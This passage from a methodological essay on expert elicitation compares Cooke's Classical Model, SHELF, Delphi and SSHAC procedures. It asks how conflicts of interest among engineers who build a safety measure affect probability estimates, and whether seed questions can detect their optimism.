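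To calculate the score, the analyst spreads the expert's probability evenly within each bin. If gᵢ is the share of the background in bin i, the information for one question is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/gᵢ) over the four bins, and the expert's score is the average over questions. Suppose the answer is a percentage and the background runs from 0 to 100. Quantiles of 10, 30 and 70 give g = (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) and a score of 0.29. Quantiles of 25, 30 and 40 score 1.46, and 27.5, 30 and 35 score 2.08, so halving a range adds roughly 0.6. The information score doesn't depend on accuracy, so an expert could get a very high one by naming three nearly identical numbers.

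An expert's performance weight, before scaling, is

w = statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy ≥ α

and zero otherwise, where α is the cut-off. The analyst divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. In the 20-seed example, if B's information score were three times A's, she would still get only about 0.2% of the weight. Colson and Cooke note that information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges cannot rescue an expert who is badly calibrated.

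Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a panel of nine experts on the damage that invasive species do in the Great Lakes. The 13 seeds were questions about matters such as the 2006 commercial fish catch, which government agencies had not yet published. The expert with the highest information score had the lowest accuracy score, below 0.00000001. Only two experts received weight. One, with an accuracy score of 0.45, got 65%, and the other, with a score of 0.10, got 35%. The remaining seven all scored below 0.001. The performance-weighted combination scored 0.93 for accuracy on the seeds, compared with 0.04 for an equal average of all nine experts. The two combinations had similar medians, but the equal average's 90% ranges were 34% wider.

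The analyst combines the experts' estimates by taking a weighted average of their distributions, not of their quantiles. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, show why with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely. Averaging the distributions spreads the probability over both ranges, which preserves the disagreement. Equally weighted averages of quantiles had accuracy scores below 0.05 in 18 of 33 panels that Colson and Cooke examined.

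The analyst tries different values of α and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the highest product of accuracy and information on the seeds. This often gives one expert all the weight, as it did in 15 of the 33 panels. A common variant calculates the information score separately for each question, so an expert counts for less on questions where she gives a wide range. With this variant, one expert got all the weight in 13 panels.

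Clients sometimes object to giving an expert zero weight. Cooke and Goossens reply that others already cover the expert's knowledge and that including the expert would only add noise. This is reasonable for an expert who scored well but had a colleague who scored slightly better. It is too generous to the seven in the Great Lakes panel. Because the method discards so much of what experts say, it matters a great deal whether the seeds identify the right people.

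### Whether performance weights beat a simple average

An alternative is to give all the experts equal weight, which requires no seeds. Cooke and Goossens compared the two approaches in 45 panels, scoring each by the product of accuracy and information. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 panels, though one of these was nearly a tie. In 27 panels, performance weights also beat the best individual expert.

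Cooke and Goossens tested the weights on the same seeds they had used to set them. The analyst picks the cut-off that makes the combination score best on those seeds, so we should expect performance weights to usually do better. A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seeds and checks the result on the others.

The decision analyst Robert Clemen did this in 2008. He removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights without it and used the new combination to predict the missing answer. Cooke reports in *Building on Foundations* that performance weights won in only 9 of 14 panels, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 21% of the time. Cooke checked Clemen's numbers and agreed with them.

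He objected to the method. Removing one seed can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of two or three, and it tends to raise the score when the expert did badly on that seed. Suppose an expert's counts on ten seeds are (0, 4, 4, 2), for a score of 0.30. Removing one of the two seeds above her 95% quantile raises her score to 0.71, while removing one from a middle bin lowers it to 0.25. She therefore gets the most weight in predicting the answers she got wrong, which puts performance weights at an unfair disadvantage.

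The example suggests the bias is real, but its size is less certain. Cooke estimates it very roughly as the difference between the 62% success rate he gives for Clemen's tests and the 84% found in later tests. Those rates come from different collections of panels, which could explain part of the difference. Holding out two seeds instead of one can also raise the weight of an expert who missed both, so the later tests probably have some of the same bias.

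Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) ran a much larger test on 62 panels. They divided each panel's seeds into two groups in every possible way, using one group to set the weights and the other to test them. A panel with 15 seeds has 32,766 such splits. Colson and Cooke later applied cross-validation to 33 panels from 2006 to 2015. Cooke and colleagues extended the work to 49 panels, setting the weights with about 80% of the seeds and testing them on the remaining 20%.

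| Test | Panels | Seeds held out | Performance weights did better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens | 45 | None | 44 panels |
| Clemen | 14 | One at a time | 9 panels |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible split | 72% of panels |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | Various splits | 26 panels |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | About 20% | 42 panels |

If the two approaches were equally good, the chance of winning in at least 42 of 49 panels would be about one in 5.5 million. But the rows are not independent, because the studies share many panels. For example, the 49 panels include the 33.

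Performance weights won mainly because their ranges were narrower. On the held-out seeds in the 49 panels, their mean accuracy score was only 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but their higher information scores more than made up the difference. With ten seeds, the test set contains only two, too few to separate good accuracy from poor, so information influences the result more than it would in a full study. A regulator who worries more about missing a disaster than about receiving a wide range might reasonably prefer equal weights. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to using them, provided their accuracy score is acceptable.

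The medians also seem to improve, though the method doesn't reward them directly. According to *Building on Foundations*, Eggstaff and colleagues found that the truth was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. The same seeds appear in thousands of splits, so these predictions provide far less evidence than 75 million independent ones would.

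### Whether the differences between experts are real

Equal weighting would make sense if differences in seed scores were just luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues created 1,000 artificial panels for each real one, giving each artificial expert a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If individual experts differed in skill, this shuffling should dilute those differences, and the real panels should look different from the artificial ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the artificial panels, compared with about two or three panels expected from luck alone.

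This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at answering seeds. It also avoids the problem of small test sets, because nothing has to be held out. But only 133 of the 516 experts in these panels had an accuracy score above 0.05, a threshold that 95% of perfectly calibrated experts should pass. A very low score is therefore too common to suggest, by itself, that an expert has a stake.

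Individual weights can be unstable too. A 2018 panel on ice sheets and sea-level rise had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, so there were 560 ways to choose 13 questions to set the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these combinations, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot validate a particular panel's weights.

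It is harder to tell whether skill on seeds carries over to targets, because nearly all the tests use seeds to predict other seeds. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed the target answers in only two of the 45 older panels. In one, portfolio managers and risk analysts predicted office rents in Dutch cities, and the true rents on the target properties became known a year later. With seeds and targets scored together, the performance-weighted combination had an accuracy score of 0.82 and the equal-weighted average had 0.005. That result is encouraging, but rents are ordinary quantities that change every quarter and have little in common with a flood that overwhelms a dike.

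When asked about this in *Building on Foundations*, Cooke asks in return whether you would give two experts equal weight on the targets if one had done very well on the seeds and the other had been wildly overconfident. Most people would not, which is a fair argument for using seeds when nothing better is available. But it does not show that the better expert's advantage will be as large on the targets.

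Cooke also has a stake in this debate. He invented the model, co-wrote most of the studies that support it, and has rejected several critical studies because of faults in their code. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) compares one critical study's figures with the published ones, panel by panel. For a groundwater panel, the critics gave the performance-weighted combination a score of 0.95, while the published score was 2.11. Anyone can check comparisons like this because Cooke and Goossens released the data, which also allowed Clemen to challenge them.

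### Why experts should answer honestly, and when they might not

Cooke wanted the weights to discourage experts from tilting their answers. A score is strictly proper if an expert can maximise her expected score only by stating her true beliefs. Cooke proves that the performance weights are asymptotically strictly proper, meaning strictly proper once the number of seeds is large enough.

The proof compares honest and dishonest answers as N grows. If the expert's beliefs are right and she states them, 2N·I follows roughly the same chi-square distribution however many seeds there are, and she can expect a positive weight. If she states something else, the observed shares settle at values different from p, so I stays above some positive number and 2N·I grows in proportion to N. Her accuracy score then falls towards zero, and she loses all her weight once it drops below the cut-off. An expert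 with B's shares would score about 0.04 with 10 seeds, 0.0007 with 20 and less than one in five million with 40. Cooke also assumes that the information score stays between fixed positive limits, so that an expert cannot make up for poor accuracy by giving ever narrower ranges.

With the ten seed questions of a typical panel, the incentive is weaker than the theorem suggests. The theorem also concerns the overall share of true values in each bin, so errors on different questions can partly cancel out.

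The most important condition is that the expert cares only about her weight. A member of the safeguard team, whose design needs a failure probability of 0.1% for approval, would also care about the panel's conclusion. She could answer every seed question honestly, earn half the weight, and then say the failure probability is 0.1% when she believes it is 1%. If an expert with the other half said 1%, the combined probability would be 0.55% instead of 1%. Her weight would not change, because the target question has no known answer to score her against.

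In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke accepts that experts could game the system in theory, but he thinks it would be easy to spot. In all his applications, he and his colleagues suspected only one expert of letting business interests shape his answers. Cooke does not explain how they would recognise an expert who answered the seed questions honestly and slanted only the answers to the target questions.

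## How SHELF and other group methods treat experts with an interest

An expert may find it harder to slant her answer to a target question if she has to defend it in front of colleagues. In the Cooke model she does not have to, because the analyst combines the answers with a formula. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the experts answer privately, discuss why they disagree and then settle on one probability distribution together. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley first released SHELF in 2008 as a package of templates, advice and software.

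In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) illustrates the procedure with a workshop he ran in 2014 for a UK Department of Health project. Five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035.

### Choosing the panel and assembling the evidence

O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts and advises against inviting anyone whose opinions are too firm to take account of other people's, or anyone who will naturally defer to someone else in the room. Experts of the first kind can send in a written judgment for the panel to consider. O'Hagan was writing about personalities, but the advice also applies to some experts with a stake in the answer. For example, a chief designer who is certain that her safeguard works could contribute in writing, and a junior engineer from her team should not sit on a panel with her.

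The workshop begins with a form called SHELF 1. The facilitator, who runs the meeting, uses it to record the participants' names, expertise, training and any conflicts of interest. O'Hagan attaches no consequence to a declared conflict, so an expert who declares one still takes part and has the same say as everyone else.

For each quantity, the facilitator then fills in a second form, SHELF 2, which lists the judgments and arguments without names. SHELF's *Elicitation Record*, a draft template for estimating what proportion of patients will survive, has headings for the evidence, the individual judgments and the group discussion, but none for interests. Anonymity may help people speak freely, but it also separates the experts' declared interests from their answers. If two of the five experts worked for the manufacturer and two of the five answers were very low, a regulator could not tell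 whether the same two people gave them. The facilitator could fix this by marking whether each answer came from an interested respondent, although a panel's only interested respondent would then lose her anonymity.

Before the workshop, the client does some initial research and drafts an evidence dossier, and the experts add anything that is missing. O'Hagan intends the dossier to stop people from relying on whatever evidence comes to mind most easily, which is often their own. It also makes it harder for a builder to talk only about successful tests when the dossier includes the failed ones. But the dossier contains only what people submit, so if the client is the manufacturer and nobody else has the test logs, a failed test may be left out.

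The experts must also agree on an exact definition of the quantity, so an outsider can object to a phrase like "provided operators follow the manual" before anyone gives a number. The training, which includes a practice elicitation, teaches experts to express uncertainty as probabilities. It should reduce confusion, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce a builder's wish for approval.

### Private answers first

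Each expert writes down a lowest and a highest plausible value. The facilitator asks them to imagine hearing that the true value is just outside this range. If they would believe this, they should widen the range. They then write down a median and, usually, two quartiles, which together divide the possible values into four parts they consider equally likely.

Private estimates matter because the first number people hear can influence their answers. O'Hagan asked about 180 people on his courses how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely it was that it had counted more than 2 million. He randomised the order of the questions. On average, those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both figures. A builder who opened a meeting by saying "one in a thousand" could have a similar effect on the rest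 of the panel.

The private answers also record what each expert was willing to say before the discussion. If an outsider starts at 1% and ends at 0.1%, a reader can ask what changed her mind. But a builder who is sincerely optimistic, or who has decided to understate the risk, will also give a low figure in private.

SHELF uses quartiles rather than the Cooke model's 5% and 95% quantiles. O'Hagan doubts that people can judge extreme quantiles well. In a small experiment, he asked course participants how long a taxi journey to Heathrow might take. Their first upper limit averaged about 90 minutes whether he had asked for a time they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. The drawback of quartiles for safety estimates is that the probability of very bad values depends heavily on the curve the facilitator fits to the middle of the distribution. The panel can reject a curve that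 looks wrong, but O'Hagan's experiment suggests that experts will find its extremes hard to judge.

### The Rational Impartial Observer

The facilitator then reveals the private answers and asks the experts to explain their differences, using the dossier where they can. SHELF does not require the experts to reach identical beliefs, and they usually don't. The facilitator asks them what a Rational Impartial Observer might reasonably believe after seeing all the answers and hearing the discussion. This imagined observer would see some merit in every expert's view but find some arguments more convincing than others.

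O'Hagan prefers to change the form of the question at this stage to discourage haggling over medians. The facilitator names three values, and the group agrees on the probability the observer would give to the true value being above or below each one.

The observer helps correct for sincere optimism. A builder can say, "I still think it fails once in a thousand years, but someone who had listened to all this would put the risk higher", without giving up her own view or criticising her team. The observer offers much less protection against deliberate understatement, because the experts, including the builders, decide which arguments would have persuaded the observer, and a builder can just as easily say that hers would have.

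O'Hagan, one of the method's developers, reports that, in his experience, experts have never failed to agree on the observer's distribution. This is evidence that the question produces agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreed answers are accurate, because a panel would also agree every time if its quieter members always gave in.

The facilitator is therefore the main protection against a dominant faction. O'Hagan warns that two or more like-minded experts can take over a discussion, and he tells facilitators that an argument is not twice as good because two people make it. Facilitators should also challenge the final answer on the observer's behalf. If the group is less uncertain than the spread of private answers suggests, and nothing in the discussion justifies this, the experts may have suppressed their doubts to reach agreement.

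Even O'Hagan's own record doesn't explain why his group gave a 20% probability to an increase of more than 4% in the rate of illness, when only one of the five experts had privately given it less than 25%. O'Hagan says the group discussed this and had reasons, but nobody wrote them down. He concedes that a reader would be right to wonder whether the figure is defensible.

### A panel with two builders

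Suppose a regulator brings together five experts to estimate how many times a new safeguard will fail per 1,000 years of operation. The regulator will approve the safeguard if there is less than a 20% chance that the rate exceeds 5. Two of the experts, A and B, built the safeguard. The last column of the table comes from fitting a lognormal curve to each expert's private answers.

| Expert | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Chance that the rate exceeds 5 |
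|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chief designer | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 6% |
| B, designer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 19% |
| C, university researcher | 3 | 6 | 12 | 57% |
| D, operator of an older version | 5 | 10 | 20 | 75% |
| E, retired inspector | 4 | 8 | 16 | 68% |

With a strong facilitator, the discussion starts from the gap between the builders and the others. The dossier shows two failures in 200 years of combined operation of the older version, or 10 per 1,000 years. A explains that her team has redesigned the part that failed. D replies that the redesign would have prevented one failure, but that the other began with a maintenance mistake that could happen again. B repeats A's argument, and the facilitator points out that it rests on the same tests as hers. The group decides that the observer would put the chance of exceeding 5 at 40%. This is lower than any outsider's private answer, but the record gives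 the reasons, and the regulator asks for more testing.

Now suppose the facilitator is weak. A speaks first and B supports her. C and E say that the builders know the design best. D mentions the maintenance mistake once, gets no response and drops it. The facilitator suggests 15%, nobody objects, and the regulator approves the safeguard. The group's answer is lower than four of the five private answers, and the record contains no good reason for it. A careful reader would notice this, but she could not tell that the two lowest answers came from the builders if the record followed SHELF's rule on anonymity.

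The first discussion was better, but it may still have produced the less accurate estimate. If the redesign also prevented maintenance mistakes, 15% could be closer to the truth. SHELF has no step that compares an expert's answer with a known truth, so neither panel would learn which estimate was closer.

A simple average of the five private probabilities is 45%. If both builders had answered zero, the average would still be 40%, so averaging limits how far two people can lower the result. Discussion has no such limit, which is why the weak facilitator's panel could reach 15%. But averaging the private answers also gives the outsiders no chance to learn about the redesign.

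### Delphi, IDEA and the SRI interview

Delphi is a compromise between the two. Experts answer in at least two rounds, usually without meeting, and see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers in between. The analyst then pools the final answers, for example by averaging them. C and E would be less likely to defer to the chief designer if they did not know which answer was hers. But they could not allow for her stake when reading her arguments unless the analyst marked which comments came from interested respondents.

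Delphi also gives experts less help with the task. O'Hagan recounts that the European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at a version of Delphi that asks for probabilities failed. The organisers had emailed detailed instructions, but the answers showed that experts had either not read or not understood them.

IDEA, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a version of Delphi with exactly two rounds and more discussion between them. Experts give their second answers individually, and the analyst combines them, sometimes using seed questions to set the weights. On the panel with the weak facilitator, D could have stopped arguing and still written down 75% at the end. IDEA protects a dissenter who doesn't want to keep arguing in the meeting, but not one whom the builders have wrongly persuaded.

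An older procedure addresses the stake directly. In *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (1975), Spetzler and Staël von Holstein of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) describe an interview with a single expert that begins with a "motivating" stage. The interviewer explains why the decision-maker needs a probability distribution, explores what the expert might gain or lose from her answer, and makes clear that the distribution does not commit her to any particular result. This could help an engineer who treats every estimate as a target that her manager will hold her to, but it would do little about one who wants approval and won't admit it, or one who doesn't realize that her hopes have affected her judgment.

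### The dispute over earthquake hazards

In the late 1980s, two large studies estimated how often earthquakes would cause strong shaking at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the NRC, covering 69 sites. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electric utilities fund, sponsored the other, which covered most of the same sites. The utilities had a stake in the results, since a higher hazard estimate could mean expensive work on their plants.

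The studies' mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, with Livermore's generally higher. Several attempts to explain the difference did not fully succeed. The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which began work in 1993. Its seven members published their conclusions in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997).

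The committee's main conclusion was that such differences come from procedure more than from earth science. The Livermore study interviewed individual experts and combined their answers. The EPRI study put geoscientists into teams to identify the sources of earthquakes, while its own analysts chose and weighted the models of how the ground would shake. Budnitz and colleagues also found that earlier studies in general had left it unclear who was responsible for the result, had given experts too little time to argue face to face, and had often fixed equal weights in advance.

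When experts are weighted equally, one extreme estimate can greatly raise the mean. Suppose four experts expect severe shaking at a site 1, 1, 2 and 2 times in 100,000 years, and a fifth expects it 100 times. The median is 2, but the mean is 21.2. An outlier like this is one way two studies can have similar medians but very different means. Budnitz and colleagues report that the Livermore and EPRI medians were much closer than the means.

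An unusually low answer changes the mean far less. If the fifth expert had said zero, the mean would have been 1.2, compared with 1.5 for the other four alone. One builder who understates a risk has a fairly small effect on an equally weighted mean, but a rival who overstates it can multiply the mean many times.

The committee's explanation does not rule out that the utilities' stake affected the results. Budnitz and colleagues chose not to search the two studies for errors or decide which was correct, and each sponsor was paying for its own study. If the stake had lowered most of the EPRI experts' estimates by a large factor, the medians should have moved apart too, but they were close. That closeness is weaker evidence against subtler effects, such as a sponsor choosing a procedure that gives extreme answers less influence. According to later NRC guidance, experts also disagreed a great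 deal within each study, so working for different sponsors cannot fully explain their disagreement.

### Separating proponents from evaluators

Budnitz and colleagues proposed giving experts separate roles. A proponent argues for a particular hypothesis. A resource expert supplies specialised knowledge, such as a map of nearby faults. An evaluator questions both, weighs the competing hypotheses and gives the probabilities. Budnitz and colleagues say that experts who have a motive to distort their judgments should be proponents rather than evaluators, because their arguments can still be useful.

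This rule is much more definite than recording a conflict on a form. A and B would present their redesign, answer questions and leave the probabilities to other people. The weakness is that Budnitz and colleagues imagine a proponent as a scientist who argues hard but accepts that her hypothesis may be wrong. A company whose income depends on approval may not be so detached, and it may control the data. Evaluators can ask for the test logs, but they can't ask about tests they don't know exist.

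The committee designed four levels of study. In the first three, one analyst or small team evaluates the evidence, and contact with outside experts increases with each level. The fourth level is for the most contentious questions. A panel of evaluators works with a technical facilitator/integrator, who leads the discussion and takes responsibility for the combined result. The evaluators first give their own estimates, then estimate what the whole scientific community would believe if all its members had the same information and had taken part in the same discussions.

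Like the Rational Impartial Observer, this second question lets experts agree without abandoning their own views. In the committee's trial workshops on ground motion, experts disagreed about which single model they would use but gave remarkably similar weights to the whole range of models. Unlike the imaginary observer, though, the community consists of real people. If 80 of the 100 people who understand a new safeguard work for firms that make it, an accurate picture of the community's beliefs will include any optimism that comes from working for those firms.

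Budnitz and colleagues also weight an outlier's view by how much of the wider community would share it. They describe an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that view 20%. If only one specialist in a hundred would agree, they suggest a weight nearer 1%. In the shaking example, this would reduce the mean from 21.2 to about 2.5. The reduction is sensible if the outlier has no good argument, which is part of their definition of an outlier. But if the outlier is right, the panel's estimate is 40 times too low. The same rule could give almost no weight to the one engineer who has noticed a fault that her industry prefers to ignore, so it matters who judges whether an argument is good.

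The organisers of a hazard study for Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, turned these roles into rules for joining and leaving the panel. Experts had to be willing to stop acting as proponents and to weigh every hypothesis by the data. The organisers could remove anyone who promoted one model to the exclusion of all others, came unprepared or became hostile. These rules deal with behaviour visible in meetings, so an evaluator could be polite, consider every model and still skew her probabilities without breaking any of them.

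Independent reviewers provide a further check. Budnitz and colleagues strongly recommend that reviewers follow a complex study while it is under way, since a flawed procedure is hard to detect from a final report. They accept that reviewers lose some independence by becoming involved. A large study can cost more than a million dollars, and a panel of the National Academies expected that only major critical facilities would ever use the full procedure.

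### Whether to exclude interested experts

Excluding interested experts is simpler, because nobody has to guess how much to discount a builder's answer. Opponents of the decision also cannot attack it over who was on the panel. Removing A and B from the example panel raises the average of the private answers from 45% to 67%. But the three remaining experts might never learn about the redesign. If 40% was the best reading of the evidence, the average without the builders is 27 percentage points too high, and the regulator might reject a safeguard that would have prevented accidents.

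Exclusion also tends to remove only the experts whose stakes are easy to identify. A rule against the manufacturer's employees would still admit a consultant who hopes to work for the manufacturer next year, or an academic whose grants depend on the safeguard being dangerous. It would not remove differences in general outlook either, such as the one over suntanning between British toxicologists in industry and those in universities.

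Including builders and disclosing their stakes keeps their knowledge on the panel. It also avoids assuming that they are optimistic, which the reactor experts in industry may not have been. But disclosure leaves readers to correct the estimates themselves. A regulator who learns that A designed the safeguard still doesn't know whether her 6% should be 7% or 60%. Disclosure also doesn't reduce her influence on C and E during the meeting, unless it makes them more sceptical.

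Regulators cannot avoid interested experts completely, because applicants write their own applications. NRC staff assumed this in their guidance on the nuclear waste repository, where the Department of Energy was to be the applicant. The NRC expected to give the judgments of the department's experts appropriate consideration, but only to supplement data, analysis and experiments, not to replace them. The regulator at least knows whose judgments these are, whereas a reader cannot separate the builders' judgments from everyone else's once a panel has merged them.

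Separating the roles seems better than either extreme when there are enough outsiders to act as evaluators, because the builders can share their knowledge with the panel without voting on the answer. But only a dozen people may understand a very new safeguard, nearly all of them on the team that built it, and outsiders would need months to learn enough to question them properly. An organiser who can't wait could still ask the builders for private estimates and publish them beside the evaluators' figure instead of combining the two. If the builders say 6% and 19% and the evaluators say 40% after hearing their arguments, the regulator can see how much its decision depends on whom it believes.

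## Can seed questions detect optimism about one's own safety measures?

A regulator who sees the builders' 6% and the evaluators' 40% has to decide whom to believe. Seed questions could help, because if the builders underestimate known risks, the regulator has a reason to distrust their figure for the new safeguard.

Using seeds in this way depends on five premises:

1. An expert who is accurate on the seeds will be accurate on the target.
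2. A stake affects an expert's answers to the seeds as it affects her answer to the target.
3. An expert cannot answer the seeds honestly and shade only the target.
4. The panel has enough seeds for a bias to show.
5. The score shows the direction of an expert's errors.

If all five are true, an optimistic builder's answers to the seed questions will show her optimism, and the Cooke model will reduce her weight. The model's score doesn't in fact show the direction of her errors, but an analyst can find it with a simple count. It is much harder to find seed questions on which her stake biases her answers as it does on the target question, and harder still to detect optimism in an expert who knows which answers the analyst can check.

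### Whether seeds resemble the target

O'Hagan accepts in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that analysts choose seed questions as similar to the target question as they can, but says the two inevitably differ because nobody knows the target's true value. The difference can be large for safety measures, because people know the true values of things that happen often enough to count or that someone has tested, while the failure that worries a regulator is usually too rare to count and has not been tested.

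An analyst can bring seed questions closer to the target question by making each seed differ from it in only one feature. Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite in a species of oyster, a new combination for which there were no data. The seeds covered the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. For a new safeguard, the seeds could cover how the older version performed at the same plants and how the new version's valve performed in other machines. Hanea and Nane caution that nobody yet knows how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects.

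Skill may also fail to transfer between kinds of question. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. The failure probability of a safeguard with a backup depends heavily on whether both parts tend to fail together, so an engineer could judge each part's failure rate well and still be badly wrong about the pair. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* adds that all the evidence for performance weights comes from measurable quantities, whereas a regulator often wants the probability of an event.

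In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke replies that critics who say seeds cannot represent targets are making a "bald assumption" of their own. He also asks why SHELF's practitioners don't check their results against observations. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) did this by giving a SHELF group questions with known answers. The group's answers did better than either an equal average or the Cooke model's combination. The panel had only three members, so this is weak evidence about which method is best, but it shows that seeds can be used with group discussion.

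Cooke is right that seed questions aren't worthless just because they imperfectly resemble the target questions. However, he suspected only one expert in his record of a business motive, so the record can't show whether doing well on seed questions still predicts doing well on target questions when an expert badly wants a particular answer.

### An engineer who passes every seed

Suppose five experts, including the engineer who designed a safeguard, estimate its yearly probability of failure. Twenty seed questions cover reliability in general, such as how often a common type of pump failed to start last year at plants where she has never worked. Her probabilities match the results perfectly, so her statistical accuracy score is 1. The four outsiders score 0.2, 0.05, 0.001 and 0.0001. For simplicity, all five have the same information score, and the analyst sets no cut-off at first.

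On the target question, all five believe the failure probability is 1%. The outsiders say 1% and the engineer says 0.1%.

| How the analyst combines the answers | Engineer's share | Combined failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 20% | 0.82% |
| Performance weights | 80% | 0.28% |
| Performance weights, keeping only the top scorer | 100% | 0.10% |
| Either kind of weights, without the engineer | 0% | 1% |

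If the regulator approves anything below 0.5%, performance weighting has changed the decision from refusal to approval. The model was applied correctly, but it assumes that the engineer's skill with pumps carries over to her answer about her own design, which is false in this case.

The analyst could recalculate the result without her. According to *Building on Foundations*, every application of the Cooke model includes a check of how the result changes when the analyst leaves out one expert or one seed question. Leaving her out would raise the combined probability from 0.28% to 1%, and the regulator would know how much depends on one person. But the rise would be just as large if she were the only expert who understood the design and 0.1% were correct.

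A check that looks only at seed scores would miss an expert's optimism about their own safety measures. De Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, removed experts one at a time from 49 panels and measured how much the accuracy score of the experts' combined estimates changed. The score was more stable in panels with more experts. But that score depends only on the seed questions, so it would be the same whether the engineer said 0.1% or 1% on the target question.

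### Why the stake may not show on ordinary seeds

The engineer could sincerely believe her 0.1% estimate after years of fixing this design's faults. That experience gives her no reason to misjudge pumps designed by other people, so seed questions about general reliability would miss sincere optimism about her own work as easily as they would miss a lie.

Seed questions could still reveal a general outlook. British toxicologists in industry were less worried than academics even about suntanning, and engineers who build safeguards might similarly expect most equipment to work. If so, the true failure counts would tend to exceed their median estimates, even for pumps. An analyst would want to know this, but the engineers' stake would not be the cause, and an outsider with the same outlook would make the same errors.

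Analysts already worry that experts' judgments of uncertainty might vary by subject. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes seed questions for a study of how people catch foodborne diseases. To address this worry, the analysts tied the questions closely to the sources of such diseases and covered five categories of question. If an expert's calibration can vary from one disease to another, an engineer who is well calibrated on other people's equipment can still be poorly calibrated on her own.

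### Answering the seeds honestly and shading the target

An expert who wants to understate the risk without being caught has to know which answers the analyst can check, and often someone tells her. In the study behind *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, facilitators told the experts that the calibration questions were meant to look for systematic tendencies in their judgments. Those experts had no obvious reason to cheat, and such openness helps experts accept the method. But an expert who built the safety measures being assessed could use the same explanation to decide which questions to answer honestly and where to understate the risk.

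Hanea and Nane suggest mixing seeds and targets in random order, mainly because they worry that experts will tire and concentrate less towards the end. They expect experts to recognise some of the seeds about the past, but think that seeds about the future may not stand out. Mixing therefore makes it harder for experts to be honest only on the seeds. But the designer of a safeguard will recognise the question about it wherever it appears, and she will know that nobody has the answer.

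The analyst could instead hide which parts of the target have known answers. Suppose the safeguard fails if a sensor misses the danger, a valve sticks or an operator responds too late. The analyst asks about each part separately and has unpublished test results for one of them, but doesn't say which. To lower the overall figure, the engineer must understate at least one part. If she chooses one at random, there is a one-in-three chance that the analyst can check it. If she understates all three, the analyst can compare one of her answers with the test results, though a single result can seldom prove that an answer was dishonest.

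This approach only covers failures that somebody has listed, and the builders usually draw up the list. If the safeguard is most likely to fail because a contractor disconnects it during maintenance, and nobody has listed that, all three answers could be honest and the total would still be too low.

### Testing the direction of errors

In the 20-seed example, experts B and C got the same score, although B expected too little harm and C too much. A better way to test for optimism is to ignore the width of the ranges and count how often the true value was worse than the expert's median.

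If an expert's medians are right, each true value is equally likely to be above or below her median. For B, 16 of the 20 true values were above. The chance of 16 or more heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.006, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

This test can flag an expert who would pass on the standard score. Suppose an expert's ranges are a little wider than B's, so that her counts in the four bins are 1, 4, 14 and 1. Her accuracy score is about 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05. But 15 of the 20 true values were above her medians, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

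The analyst has to decide which direction counts as optimistic before reading the answers, because an analyst who chose afterward could make almost anyone look biased. An optimistic median is below the true value when the seed question is about how many people were hurt, but above it when the question is about how many accidents a measure prevented.

Poorly chosen seeds can also make unbiased experts look biased. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan suggests that experts might seem overconfident when they are not because researchers may unconsciously pick questions with interesting answers, which can mean surprising ones. The same habit could distort the direction test. An analyst who takes seeds from well-known accidents will tend to pick accidents that were worse than anyone expected, which will make even an unbiased expert seem optimistic.

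The other panellists' answers provide a check on this. If the true values were also above the outsiders' medians for 15 or 16 of the 20 seed questions, B's result more likely reflects the choice of seeds, or optimism shared across the field, than her stake. If the outsiders' counts were near 10, the seeds are probably fair and the errors specific to B.

### How many seeds the test needs

An optimistic expert can pass the direction test. The table shows how often the test would detect optimism that puts 70% of true values above an expert's medians, at the 5% significance level. Because the counts are whole numbers, the actual rate of false alarms is below 5%.

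| Seeds | True values above the median needed | Chance of flagging an unbiased expert | Chance of detection if 70% are above | Chance of detection if 95% are above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1% | 15% | 91% |
| 20 | 15 | 2% | 42% | over 99% |
| 40 | 26 | 4% | 81% | over 99% |

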